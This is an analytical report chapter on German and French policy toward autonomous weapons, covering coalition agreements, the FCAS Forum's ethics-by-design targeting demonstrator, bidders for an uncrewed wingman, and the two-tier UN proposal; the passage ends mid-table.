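German opponents of autonomous weapons often start from human dignity, which Article 1 of the constitution declares inviolable. The drafters put it first in 1949 because of what the Nazi state had done. In 2006 the Constitutional Court relied on it to strike down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges objected that the state would be using the passengers as mere objects to save others. Opponents argue that software also treats a person as a mere object when it kills based on a sensor reading. In 2019 the synod of the Protestant Church in Germany called for an international ban on autonomous weapons.

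The ruling gives opponents of lethal autonomy only limited support. It protected innocent passengers, and the judges said that dignity would not forbid shooting down an aircraft with only attackers aboard. Opponents therefore need a further reason why software should not kill soldiers whom an enemy may lawfully kill. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a report by parliament's technology assessment office, argues that identifying someone does not establish that he is a legitimate target, because that also depends on his behaviour and intentions. It adds that it is hard to imagine how a wounded soldier could surrender to an autonomous weapon. This objection is strong against a wingman that bombs troops but weaker in air combat, where crews rarely have a way to surrender, although the law protects anyone who has baled out.

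Another argument is that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Some of its proponents work for the armed forces. In the position paper *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*, Fraunhofer VVS, a group of German defence research institutes, insists that a human must direct lethal force, "for only humans can be held accountable". The group discourages autonomous systems that target people directly. It also holds that a person who only answers yes or no to a proposal from software lacks effective control, which requires understanding the whole situation. By that standard, an operator's authorisation of an MQ-28 shot would count as effective control only if the operator knew enough to judge the shot.

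But Fraunhofer VVS considers a ban unrealistic and instead wants such weapons regulated from development through to use. It thinks the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, must be able to match adversaries who use them, and that more precise attacks could spare civilians. It also points out that nobody could fight off a large swarm of drones by selecting each target individually. People who agree that only humans bear responsibility can therefore still disagree about whether a human must approve every shot.

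Since a Constitutional Court ruling of 1994, the German government has needed the Bundestag's approval to send troops into armed operations abroad. Opponents also argue from this requirement that members must answer to voters for the missions they approve, and can hardly do so if they cannot foresee how the software will behave. This is a good reason for members to demand information but a weaker reason for a ban, because parliament approves missions rather than single shots and could also approve a mission in which software chose some targets.

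In *Autonomous Technology Prompts Ethics Considerations For German FCAS*, Osborne attributes the German public's wariness of military force to the country's wartime past. That past also shaped the Bundeswehr, which West Germany founded in 1955 and whose doctrine expects soldiers to follow their conscience as well as their orders. Fraunhofer VVS quotes an early text's warning that a soldier without moral commitments could become "a mere functionary of violence". Software cannot refuse an order on grounds of conscience, so letting it choose targets removes a check that the Bundeswehr has valued since its foundation.

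The left-wing party Die Linke has made the case against autonomous weapons most plainly of the German parties. In a 2022 parliamentary question, its members wrote that Germany should reject them on ethical and legal grounds and seek to outlaw them. They also blamed the commercial interests of technology and arms companies for the lack of a ban. The SPD and the Greens share much of the ethical objection but have accepted narrower wording while in government.

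Outside parliament, FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021) printed an open appeal to party leaders by researchers in AI and computer science. They wanted the next government to outlaw autonomous weapons and leave the Bundeswehr's drones unarmed. The German Peace Society (DFG-VK), which published *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2024), unites pacifists and conscientious objectors. Pacifists go further than the researchers because they object to the shooting itself, so requiring human approval of each shot would not satisfy them.

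### What three coalition agreements promised

German parties usually sign a coalition agreement before they form a government, which binds them politically but is not enforceable in court. The wording on autonomous weapons became narrower in the 2021 agreement, and the 2025 agreement has none in the chapters where a reader would expect it.

| | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | CDU, CSU, SPD | SPD, Greens, FDP | CDU, CSU, SPD |
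| Rejection | "Autonome Waffensysteme, die der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind, lehnen wir ab" | "Letale Autonome Waffensysteme, die vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind, lehnen wir ab" | None in the foreign and defence chapters |
| In English | We reject autonomous weapon systems that are beyond human control | We reject lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely beyond human control | |
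| International aim | "Wir wollen sie weltweit ächten" (we want to outlaw them worldwide) | "Deren internationale Ächtung treiben wir aktiv voran" (we are actively promoting their international outlawing) | None in the foreign and defence chapters |
| Uncrewed aircraft | Arms control for armed ones | Arming allowed, with conditions | More support for uncrewed systems, including combat-capable ones |

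The promise in the *Koalitionsvertrag 2018* (2018) was already ambiguous, because "ächten" can mean either to ban by treaty or to condemn. The Berlin think tank SWP (2021) noted that the wording did not have to mean a legally binding ban.

In their 2021 agreement, the parties added the words "lethal" and "completely". Die Linke objected that "completely" left a great deal of room for interpretation, and asked the government to explain both words. In its September 2022 answer, *Internationale Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*, the federal government declined to comment because the parties had negotiated the agreement and it was not a government document.

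The German government distinguished three kinds of weapons and rejected only fully autonomous ones, which it defined as "completely" removed from human control. Weapons with autonomous functions can do certain things without human involvement but always remain within a framework of human control. Automated weapons follow fixed if-then rules.

These definitions do not settle whether a wingman could be ordered to attack any bomber of a given type inside a marked area for ten minutes. The government could treat the limits on type, area and time as a framework of human control and permit the order, or it could judge them too loose, because it never specified how much control such a framework must provide. Germany's rejection of fully autonomous weapons therefore has the same weakness as Britain's.

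The negotiators of the current government considered repeating the old aim. CDU, CSU & SPD's *Arbeitsgruppe 12 (Verteidigung, Außen, Entwicklung, Menschenrechte)* (2025), a working group's draft from March, contained a sentence seeking to outlaw fully autonomous systems that act entirely outside human control. The draft put this sentence in square brackets, which it used for wording still in dispute. The draft does not show which party wanted the sentence or who opposed it.

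The foreign and defence chapters of the *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025) omit this promise. In a less noticed change, the negotiators also added a mention of combat capability to the draft's commitment to promote uncrewed systems, which now reads "unbemannte (auch kampffähige) Systeme" (uncrewed systems, including combat-capable ones). Omitting the promise does not repeal earlier policy or authorise an autonomous weapon, but opponents inside the coalition can no longer hold their partners to an agreed sentence.

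### The fight over the Heron TP

The Heron TP is a large Israeli drone that Germany leased as a stopgap until a European model was ready. A crew on the ground flies it and decides when to fire. In 2018 the coalition agreed to lease it but postponed deciding whether to arm it until the Bundestag had examined the legal and ethical questions.

By late 2020 the defence ministry and the Christian Democrats considered that examination complete. They argued that an armed drone could protect German soldiers abroad from an ambush when no other aircraft was near enough to help. The SPD's leaders would not agree and asked for more debate. Norbert Walter-Borjans, then one of the party's two chairs, thought the line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick was extremely thin. Fritz Felgentreu disagreed with his leaders and resigned as the SPD's defence spokesman.

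A year later, in the *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025* (2021), the SPD changed its position and agreed with the Greens and the FDP to allow armed drones under "verbindlichen und transparenten Auflagen" (binding and transparent conditions). The parties accepted that such drones could help protect soldiers on missions abroad. They required the government to take account of ethics and security policy and to follow international law, and they rejected extralegal killings. In April 2022 the Bundestag's committees approved the purchase of missiles for the Heron TP.

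The parties had made their promise and narrowed the wording on autonomous weapons before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the invasion was not the cause of either. The war probably made the vote on the missiles easier, and it clearly sped up later purchases. In September 2022 the federal government reported no projects to buy loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target. By 2025 the defence ministry had ordered some for trials. The war may also have contributed to the omission from the 2025 agreement, though the negotiators gave no reason for it.

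It is harder to tell whether voters have changed their minds. Die Linke's question cites a 2019 Ipsos survey in which 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 61 percent across 26 countries. But the survey predates the invasion by three years, and it asked about lethal autonomous weapons in general. Someone who opposes them in general might still accept a wingman that shot down bombers heading for a German city.

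The Heron TP is an imperfect precedent for an uncrewed wingman. It shows that a coalition party could block an armed drone even with a human in the loop, so a promise of human approval may not be enough to win political consent. But because the drone's crew decides each shot, parliament did not have to settle how far a commander may delegate the choice of targets. The 2021 conditions were also meant for missions abroad, for which parliament could debate a mandate in advance. Germany would need wingmen mainly to defend itself and its NATO allies, and an attack might leave parliament little time to write detailed conditions.

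### What constrained the FCAS remote carriers

The Bundestag had considerable power over FCAS because its budget committee must approve large defence contracts, usually those above 25 million euros. In June 2021 the committee released about 4.5 billion euros for the programme. Members worried mainly about cost, intellectual property and German companies' share of the work, and kept later payments subject to further votes. None of the published conditions appears to have covered who could authorise a remote carrier's attack.

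The German government made its clearest statement in its 2022 answer to Die Linke. It wrote that the principle of human control would apply to FCAS, as to every Bundeswehr weapon, and that research and development would take account of what this required. Die Linke had also asked which parts of FCAS would be autonomous or partly autonomous. The government classified that part of its answer at Germany's lowest secrecy level and made it available to authorised readers in parliament, so members could read it but not debate it freely.

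The documented constraint on the remote carriers was therefore a principle, along with the government's general rejection of fully autonomous weapons. Several stricter limits are only presumptions:

- that a person would have had to approve each target, since the principle of human control could also have allowed limits set in advance;
- that parliament had made its money conditional on a human in the loop;
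- that engineers had removed some function from the design because of German objections.

The classified answer may contain such a limit. The programme also had an expert panel on the responsible use of new technology, but its advice did not bind the government. The partners abandoned the joint fighter before anyone had built a remote carrier, so there was no finished design to exclude anything from. If the combat cloud survives, the government's principle would presumably apply to the German part.

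Die Linke objected that a network of aircraft, drones, ships and satellites is hard to classify as a whole, because one part may act entirely by itself while people control another. This objection will still apply after the programme ends. The government's three categories, like the American definitions, suit a single weapon better than a network. In a network, a person might control each aircraft in some sense without anybody having judged the target.

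### The competition to supply a German wingman

Germany did not wait for FCAS to produce a wingman, and companies are competing to supply one much sooner. UNIAN reported that Boeing and the German arms company Rheinmetall planned to deliver the MQ-28 to the Bundeswehr in 2029. They are offering the larger version, whose internal bays hold two AIM-120 missiles or four Small Diameter Bombs. Airbus showed its new U760 Ravenstorm wingman at the Berlin air show in June 2026 and has also worked on a German version of the American XQ-58A Valkyrie. Helsing, a Munich military AI company, presented its CA-1 Europa in 2025. Another German company, Quantum Systems, brought its Pulse P19 to Berlin, and UNIAN reported that the aircraft could serve as an uncrewed fighter. The government does not appear to have announced a winner by early December.

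The bidders have said little publicly about human approval, and not all of it concerns the aircraft on offer. Boeing has the most evidence, because operators authorised both of the MQ-28's reported weapon releases. When Airbus showed an earlier wingman concept in 2024, it described the pilot of the accompanying fighter as the final decision-making authority. That description would still allow the pilot to set limits and leave the choice of target to software.

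When Helsing launched its HX-2 strike drone in December 2024, it promised that a person would stay in or on the loop for critical decisions, which leaves open whether anyone must approve an attack. In 2025 its software flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in simulated long-range combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. This left the final step to the pilot, but Helsing's CA-1 will have no pilot aboard.

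Germany could not authorise a shot from an MQ-28 the way Australia did in its missile test, because it has no Wedgetail. The Luftwaffe would have to authorise it from a ground station, another command aircraft or a Eurofighter, whose pilot is usually the only crew member.

Buying an existing aircraft also gives Germany less influence over its design than it had in FCAS. The 2025 coalition promised to accept partner countries' certifications where possible instead of repeating them. This makes sense for checks on an engine or landing gear but should not extend to the Article 36 weapons review, because an Australian certificate would not show whether German commanders could lawfully use the aircraft as they intended.

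The coalition also wants to speed up parliament's part in procurement and recommends raising the threshold above which the budget committee must vote. A fleet of armed wingmen would almost certainly cost more than any new threshold, so the committee should still get a vote. It could use that vote to require a person to select each target, or to state openly that limits set in advance are enough.

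## The FCAS forum: building responsibility into the design

The German government promised that the principle of human control would apply to FCAS. Airbus and a Fraunhofer research institute had already set up a working group to turn such principles into instructions for engineers. The group published its minutes and a mock-up of an operator's targeting screen, whereas Boeing has not published what an MQ-28 operator sees. The group did not publish evidence that people make sound decisions with its screen.

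### Founders, members and standing

Airbus Defence and Space founded the forum with Fraunhofer FKIE, an institute that works on information processing and ergonomics. The group first met in Bavaria on 26 September 2019. Janes reported its public launch on 14 May 2020 with 17 experts, and wrote that it would last as long as the FCAS programme. The group's German name means "working group on technology responsibility", and its website calls it the FCAS Forum.

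The participant lists in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* include officials from the defence and foreign ministries, the president of the foreign intelligence service, air force generals and Airbus engineers. Theologians, arms control researchers, representatives of political foundations and a novelist also took part. Wolfgang Koch, FKIE's chief scientist, and Florian Keisinger, who managed Airbus's campaign for FCAS, led the meetings.

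According to Fraunhofer FKIE, the members work without pay and answer only to their consciences, and their task is to "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails. The ministry's head of FCAS attended most meetings, so the advice reached the customer directly, but neither Airbus nor the government has to accept the proposals.

The group was German, which its members knew was a weakness in a programme with three partners. In the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020), participants noted that engineers had no official exchange on ethics with France or Spain. John Reyels of the foreign ministry advised against burdening the partners with Germany's domestic arguments, and thought France might accept guidelines more readily than binding rules.

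Colonel Luis Villar, who ran Spain's national FCAS office, attended the meeting of 1 October 2021. He is the only Spanish official on the published lists, which run to March 2023 and name no French officials. The FCAS Forum (2021) recorded that France had its own procedures. French and German Airbus employees discussed the subject among themselves, but nobody from Dassault appears on the lists. Dassault led development of the fighter whose pilot might have had to approve a remote carrier's attack.

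### From a principle to a button

When the founders presented the group, Reimund Neugebauer, then president of the Fraunhofer society, said it would look for ways to ensure full human control "at all times and under all circumstances". He called the method "ethical and legal compliance by design". Engineers would build ethical and legal principles into the design from the beginning, when changes are still cheap.

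Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, offered the group a procedure for this in October 2020. Developers first describe the system and everyone it could affect, including people who will never use it. They then collect the values at stake, sometimes as many as 200, and managers rank them. Engineers turn the most important into requirements. Participants in the discussion suggested keeping a register of the reasons for each choice, so that developers could revise the ranking if their expectations proved wrong. Koch wanted to adapt a related engineering standard, IEEE 7000, though the group later noted that a standard for civilian products might not fully suit a weapon.

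The table shows how two principles could become parts of the group's targeting screen. The group published no such list of requirements, so the second column is inferred from the screen.

| Principle | Requirement | Function in software | Operator's display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is responsible for the choice of target | The operator can judge the software's proposal | A program estimates which parts of the image led to the proposal | Highlighted parts of the vehicle, with buttons to confirm, reject or investigate |
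| An attack follows the rules of engagement | The system compares each proposed target with those rules | Fixed checks, where a rule is clear enough to program | The result of the check beside the target |

Each step preserves less of the principle. A tester can easily check that the highlighting appears, but checking that the operator has understood it is much harder.

Airbus engineers had first tried a more general approach. Their white paper, *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, by Azzano, Boria and colleagues, was an initial assessment that identified eight possible uses of AI in the programme and applied a European Union checklist of 131 questions to some of them. At the meeting recorded in the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), a participant objected that the checklist would suit Facebook just as well and that nobody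 could derive a design from it. The participant wanted to study particular uses in detail, with pilots involved. The group decided there to build a demonstrator.

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

The demonstrator is a web application in which the user plays the operator of a drone flying ahead of other forces. The scenario in the FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021) is an attack on an enemy power relay station near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis. Two batteries of SA-22s, Russian air-defence vehicles with missiles and guns, guard the station. Two more batteries move in while military convoys pass through the area as a distraction. The user must find the SA-22s and assess as many vehicles as possible before the enemy detects the drone and shoots it down.

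The SA-22 is a good choice of target because it is dangerous and easy to misidentify. It can launch a missile four to six seconds after acquiring a target. It sits on a heavy four-axle truck that resembles many civilian and friendly military trucks, and its crew can hide the weapons under a tarpaulin.

Airbus's recognition software marks vehicles in the video and gives each a percentage score. On the published screen, four vehicles have scores of 62, 65, 70 and 83 percent. A panel for the vehicle scored at 83 percent identifies it as an SA-22 and shows an enlarged picture with its radar and cannon labelled. The panel also has entries for the rules of engagement and signals intelligence, which could reveal whether the vehicle's radar is transmitting. The operator can confirm the identification, reject it or ask for more information.

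Koch described the intended procedure in a 2021 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The operator can see which sensor "tipped the scales" and the confidence level the system assigns to each kind of evidence, and can confirm that the rules of engagement permit the target. These detailed checks are optional, so an operator in a hurry could apparently confirm a target on the percentage alone.

The highlighting also explains less than it seems to. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the builders received Airbus's software as a black box and could not inspect its reasoning. They used LIME, a technique that varies an image, observes how the software's output changes and fits a simpler model to the results. The resulting heat map shows which areas of the image seem to have influenced the output, but it doesn't establish that the software recognised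 a radar or that a radar was there.

In April, the first sketch of the FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021) had buttons labelled "Engage", "Ignore" and "Review". By October, "Confirm" and "Reject" had replaced the first two. The minutes record no reason for the change. Pressing "Engage" would have authorised an attack, whereas pressing "Confirm" apparently accepts only an identification. The later demonstrator therefore covers a step on which an attack depends, but not the authorisation to engage.

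The application records how users react, but Osswald and colleagues report no results from users, such as error rates, decision times or a comparison with people who worked without the heat map. What the group learned came mostly from discussion. The German air force told the builders that finding the SA-22s without AI would be hopeless. The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) records that participants noted clever camouflage could deceive the software. The demonstrator therefore helps engineers find out what to build, but it is not yet evidence that a person with this screen controls the choice of target.

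### What the members disagreed about

Full human control at all times was already in doubt at the October 2020 meeting. Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief architect for FCAS, told the group that software would only support a human in the loop, who would keep ultimate control, but he admitted that no ethical guideline yet settled how far the system could take decisions away from the operator. In response to the idea of a constant human in the loop, Koch said that people often have no time to react manually to very fast threats. He wanted to decide which tasks a machine could take over, and distinguished between autonomous weapons used against machines and those used against people. Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic military bishop, warned that nobody would feel responsible for the acts of a fully autonomous weapon.

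Koch went further in his 2021 essay, calling an official promise to always keep a human in the loop of uncrewed aircraft "misleading". He argued that fully automated weapons on such aircraft could be justifiable or even necessary in some situations. Koch, the chief scientist of a Fraunhofer institute, thus considered the goal set by the Fraunhofer society's president too strict, at least in its most literal form.

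Their positions are compatible if control includes decisions made in advance. Koch later gave the example of a frigate whose commander deliberately switches on automatic defences against sea-skimming missiles. The commander is responsible for that choice, but few readers of the founding statement would have expected "full human control" to include a weapon that fires without further approval.

In April 2021 the members argued about how long an operator would have to make a decision. The proposed scenario allowed 30 seconds, which one participant called very unrealistic in an aircraft, where three to five seconds was more usual. Others answered that good design must give the operator more time by collecting and processing information earlier, and that the pilot would have less flying to do. The reply was that a pilot would still rarely be able to give a situation on the ground five minutes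 of undivided attention. Earlier information should help with a stationary target, but it would help much less with an SA-22 that had just driven out from under trees.

Participants disagreed about the percentages in October 2021. Those on the legal side argued that rules of engagement never set a percentage at which to fire, and that the person who acts "has to be sure" and is legally responsible. Operators replied that fog, stress and haste make every such choice a matter of probability, with or without AI. Both have a point, because the legal duty to take feasible precautions does not require certainty. If the scores were accurate probabilities, about 17 of every 100 vehicles marked 83 percent would be something other than an SA-22. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what else is nearby, since hitting empty decoys would waste weapons but hitting construction lorries could kill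 civilians.

The group was complacent about the Patriot air-defence system. According to the group's October 2022 minutes, Patriot's automation had raised no significant issues in 30 years because people performed the critical functions. But a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado in 2003 after relying on the software's wrong classification. The members planned to study Patriot's controls, so they may have corrected this view later.

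According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), someone asked who would be responsible if the human in the loop made a mistake. The answer was that investigators would look for failures anywhere in the chain of command. Participants also asked what would happen if communications failed, but the minutes contain no answer.

### The case for superior technology

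Koch and Ansgar Rieks defended the group's approach in a 2024 *Ethics and Armed Forces* interview, "If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act". Koch argued that responsible action requires superior technology, because good intentions achieve little without the means to carry them out. Rieks, a retired deputy chief of the German air force who took part in the group, added that a clearer picture of the battlefield and more accurate weapons make it easier to respect ethical limits. He said that if Germany renounced AI and its enemies did not, he would have met his responsibility completely but would "lose every conflict".

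Rieks also disputed the idea that AI pushes people out of decisions. He argued that people can stay in the loop only if software processes the data fast enough for them to keep up. This is plausible in the demonstrator's scenario, where nobody could search the whole area unaided before the drone was lost.

The argument is much stronger for software that finds and sorts targets than for software that chooses which ones to attack. An air force could use the first and still require a person to select every target. Precision also helps only after someone has chosen the right target. Koch admitted that the war in Ukraine surprised him. He had long expected algorithms to clear the fog of war and permit surgical precision, but found that the transparent battlefield there was lethal. He reasonably concluded that responsible design was even more urgent, but his observation also weakens the claim that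 better technology makes war more humane.

Rieks wanted the pilot to be able to override the machine at all times. He cited the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009, when the pilot chose an option the machine would almost certainly have rejected. But he also cited the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in which a controller's instruction contradicted the aircraft's automatic warnings. Overriding the machine is valuable when the person knows something the software does not, but it becomes dangerous if the person is only rushed.

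### Objections and replies

Airbus hoped to build much of FCAS, so it had an interest in the panel's conclusions. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* confirms that Airbus contracted the institute and a software company, DMI, to develop the demonstrator. In October 2020, Spiekermann told the panel's members that companies were desperately seeking principles to "sell to the press", and Reyels suggested to them that compliance by design could increase exports.

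None of this proves that Airbus steered the discussion. The members were unpaid, and the minutes include remarks that a publicity department would probably have cut. Bruno Fichefeux, as Airbus's head of FCAS, wrote in the FCAS Forum's *Experts panel* that the project needed people with a more critical perspective. The group also needed Airbus's engineers, because outsiders could hardly have changed the design without them. The funding may have influenced the choice of example more than the discussion. The demonstrator runs Airbus software on video from an Airbus training simulator, and its targets are military vehicles. A panel with its own budget might have chosen a harder case, such as armed men in a crowded street.

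A more serious weakness is that the group's advice is not binding. *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (Koch and Grohs, 2023) ends its timeline of the group's work with a new technology roadmap, due in July 2023, and asks whether the roadmap would put the group's insights into practice. No public document appears to answer that question. The founders' best reply is that they wanted to influence the specification. In October 2021 the group expected designers to receive ethical requirements alongside technical ones. A requirement in a contract would bind Airbus far more firmly than a panel's opinion, but the defence ministry would have had to include it.

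Some scholars of technology doubt that any screen could provide the control the group wanted. Opening every check for every vehicle would lose the speed that justified the software, but an operator who skips the checks has to trust it. A label on a radar doesn't explain why the software identified it as a radar, or as part of an SA-22. On a busy street, the software would also have to leave some vehicles out. If it showed only those scoring above 68 percent, two of the four on the published screen would disappear, including a real SA-22 that the operator might never learn about.

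A precise figure such as 83 percent may also make operators more likely to defer to the software. These critics conclude that it would be wrong to hold the operator fully responsible for an error the system helped cause.

Koch accepts part of this. He told Ethics and Armed Forces that AI will always be something of a black box and that explanations can make it at best a "gray box". He compared the operator with a hunter who does not know what goes on in his dog's mind but has trained it and knows how to use it. In his 2021 essay he also wrote that systems must train their users to be vigilant. Rieks wanted the software to indicate how certain its outputs were.

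The comparison with the dog is helpful but incomplete, because a hunter sees when the dog has fetched the wrong bird, while an operator may never find out what was under the tarpaulin. The trade-off between speed and checking is also less strict than the critics suggest, because an operator could concentrate on doubtful cases. But the software's own score would probably determine which cases looked doubtful, so the operator could miss a mistake that the software had scored with high confidence.

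An experiment in the demonstrator could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could give pilots deliberately wrong identifications, some with heat maps and some without, and count how many the pilots caught in five seconds and in 30. If the heat maps made no difference, the group's main example of designed-in control would have failed. If they helped, critics would have to explain why the heat maps were still not enough.

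### The forum after June 2026

Neither Airbus nor FKIE appears to have announced the end of the working group after the joint fighter project collapsed, and the group's website was still online in late August. But the group had gone quiet publicly long before. In May 2026 its home page, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, still featured the minutes of a March 2023 meeting. Work continued after that meeting, and Koch said in the 2024 interview that the group was studying dilemmas in the deciding and acting stages, which the demonstrator had largely left out. No results appear to be public.

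Fraunhofer has carried the idea into a research area described on its web page *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)*. The page is undated but was online by 18 June 2026, so Fraunhofer may have planned the work before the fighter project ended. FACT keeps the aim of "ethical and legal compliance by design" and builds on earlier research into air combat systems. It also says, much as Koch does, that responsibility requires effective control of automated functions, not just a human in the loop.

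The page refers only to research institutions, government agencies and other partners. It mentions neither Airbus nor the working group, both of which appear in Fraunhofer's older *Future Combat Air System*, and it contains no commitment to publish minutes or include outside critics. FACT could make the work less dependent on one manufacturer but also harder for outsiders to follow.

Even if Germany buys a ready-made wingman, the defence ministry could ask each bidder to show what evidence operators see before they authorise an attack, and to test how often those operators catch the software's mistakes.

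## France, Germany and the proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest

France and Germany abandoned their joint fighter in June 2026, but they still promote a shared position on autonomous weapons at the UN. Since 2021 they have proposed that states ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. A wingman that chose its own targets within limits set by a commander would be regulated, not banned. The French reasoning is easier to follow than the German because an official committee has defined the weapons France rejects.

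### What France refuses and what it accepts

Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, promised in April 2019 that Terminator would not march in the Bastille Day parade. In January 2020 she asked the ministry's independent ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, delivered in April 2021, divides the weapons into two kinds.

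The committee defines a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the limits people have set, and then use the new rules to attack without a commander having assessed the situation. A partially autonomous weapon stays within a limited time and area. A commander who has assessed the situation may let its software identify and even engage targets. The weapon must have safeguards against faults, hijacking, and commanders who stop assessing the situation or reporting what happened.

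Suppose a French commander gives a wingman the same order as before, to attack any bomber of a given type inside a marked area for ten minutes. By the committee's definition, this wingman is only partially autonomous, because the commander set the limits and the software cannot change them. It would be fully autonomous if its software could extend the area to follow a fleeing bomber or add the escorting fighters to its list of targets.

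France's refusal therefore does not depend on whether a person picks the target. Under the usual definition, the first wingman is already an autonomous weapon. The committee knew of a similar definition in a July 2020 report by two members of parliament, Gouttefarde and de Ganay, which covered any weapon that could choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. If the committee had adopted that definition and kept its refusal, France would have had to give up the first wingman as well as the second.

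The French committee wanted France to refuse to use, make or export fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons would break the chain of command and offer no assurance of respect for the law of armed conflict. In its view, they would also violate the constitutional principle of free disposal of the armed forces, which leaves decisions about using force to the president and the government. The committee also thought that handing over the killing to software would offend the honour and dignity of French soldiers. German opponents worry about the dignity of the person killed.

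These are good arguments against a weapon that can rewrite its orders, but most of them are weak against one that follows its orders. The committee accepted weapons that follow their orders partly because software could react faster than people and protect soldiers from attacks by swarms of drones. It also thought the public would accept some uses more easily than others. One example, close to what a wingman might do, was attacking an aircraft that had entered a no-fly zone. This might seem legitimate, perhaps even against a crewed aircraft, if there was enough assurance that bystanders would not be hurt.

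Acceptance came with conditions. Several of them would apply directly to a wingman:

- Commanders must give every mission an objective, limits of time and area, and rules of engagement.
- Only the chain of command may change the objectives during a mission or cancel it.
- However urgent the situation, the chain of command must explicitly approve any new set of limits.
- One wingman may not give another a mission beyond the original limits without that approval.
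- The weapon needs mechanisms that guarantee human control, including an emergency shutdown where appropriate.

The committee acknowledged that its distinction was weakest in exceptional circumstances, when it could not rule out that commanders might gain an advantage by letting a weapon exceed its limits and find that acceptable. It therefore wanted the boundary to rest on "technical or organisational" guarantees rather than on good intentions. A technical guarantee might be a map boundary that the wingman's software cannot change. An organisational guarantee could be just a procedure, which commanders under pressure would find much easier to set aside.

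The opinion was advisory. According to ActuIA's *Intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*, the ministry said it would study the text carefully and condemned any desire to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons. France (2021) then based a UN paper, CCW/GGE.1/2021/WP.4, on the committee's recommendations. The distinction has shaped French diplomacy since then, regardless of its status in the armed forces' internal orders.

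### The drone for the Rafale

After the joint fighter failed, France accelerated the F5 upgrade of its Rafale fighter, which it wants to fly with drones (Newdick, 2026, *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*). The most ambitious of these drones is a stealthy combat aircraft from Dassault. The company promised "autonomous control (with man-in-the-loop)" in *Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off*, and Wall's *France Moves Forward On Rafale F5, UCAV* specifies that this person will be a member of the Rafale's crew. An officer of the French defence AI agency went further in October 2026, saying that the last decision must remain with a human (Boursorama, *A l'ère des drones de combat et de l'IA*).

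If Dassault and the officer meant that a person would approve each attack, they promised more than the ethics committee asks for. But neither statement is a rule on weapons release, since Dassault was describing a product and the officer was answering a question about whether aircraft would still need people aboard. France could later let a Rafale pilot set a target type, an area and a time for the drone, and still truthfully say that it refuses fully autonomous weapons.

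Pilot workload is one reason France might want to let drones make some decisions themselves. Boursorama reports that France does not intend to make a Rafale pilot fly several drones as well, so the AI agency is working out which decisions each aircraft can take. A related tool, which may arrive as early as 2027, is software in a targeting pod that would search images for vehicles and other possible threats. The crew would pick targets from the small pictures it selected.

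Such a tool would fall outside the ethics committee's opinion, which excludes software that only helps a person decide. The opinion also seems to exclude a drone whose software identifies targets but leaves the crew to decide whether to engage them. This is a gap, because the committee warned that people can trust a machine blindly. A crew that always accepted the software's suggestions would still be in the loop, but the committee's conditions on partially autonomous weapons would not protect anyone from the software's mistakes.

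France may first face this problem with foreign drones. Mishra's *France plans trials of AI-powered 'wingmen' for Rafale jets by 2028* reports that an updated military planning law of August 2026 schedules the first trials of companion drones with the Rafale for 2028. Buzzarena's *Rafale F5* reports that the law aims for a demonstrator of the stealth drone by 2035, and that Dassault's chief executive complained to senators in July that the government had still not launched the full programme. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the air force, admitted that France was behind other countries, including Australia, and said it might buy foreign drones for the 2028 trials.

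The ethics committee had already recommended that risk analysis cover weapons bought off the shelf, and that France pay particular attention to how far it controls the technology behind their critical functions. If France tried out an MQ-28, it would need to know whether the software could change the limits of a mission, which Boeing has not made public.

### From a declaration to a ban with conditions

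In a paper for the experts' meeting in November 2017, France and Germany first proposed a political declaration that would not be legally binding, rather than a ban, and a committee of technical experts to follow new developments. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists the paper as CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4. Theatrum Belli's *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles* explains that France knew how hard it would be to reach a treaty banning the weapons, and wanted the declaration to uphold human control over the use of force.

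In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017), campaigners counted non-binding declarations among the "weak and unambitious" ideas at the talks. By August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile had made a rival proposal to negotiate a treaty, according to *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) combined a ban with regulation. The two governments kept the idea of an expert committee but added a commitment not to develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden joined them in sponsoring a *Working paper* (2022), which used the name "two-tier approach". The later papers are in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* and *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

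| Document | Date | Sponsors | Italy | Spain |
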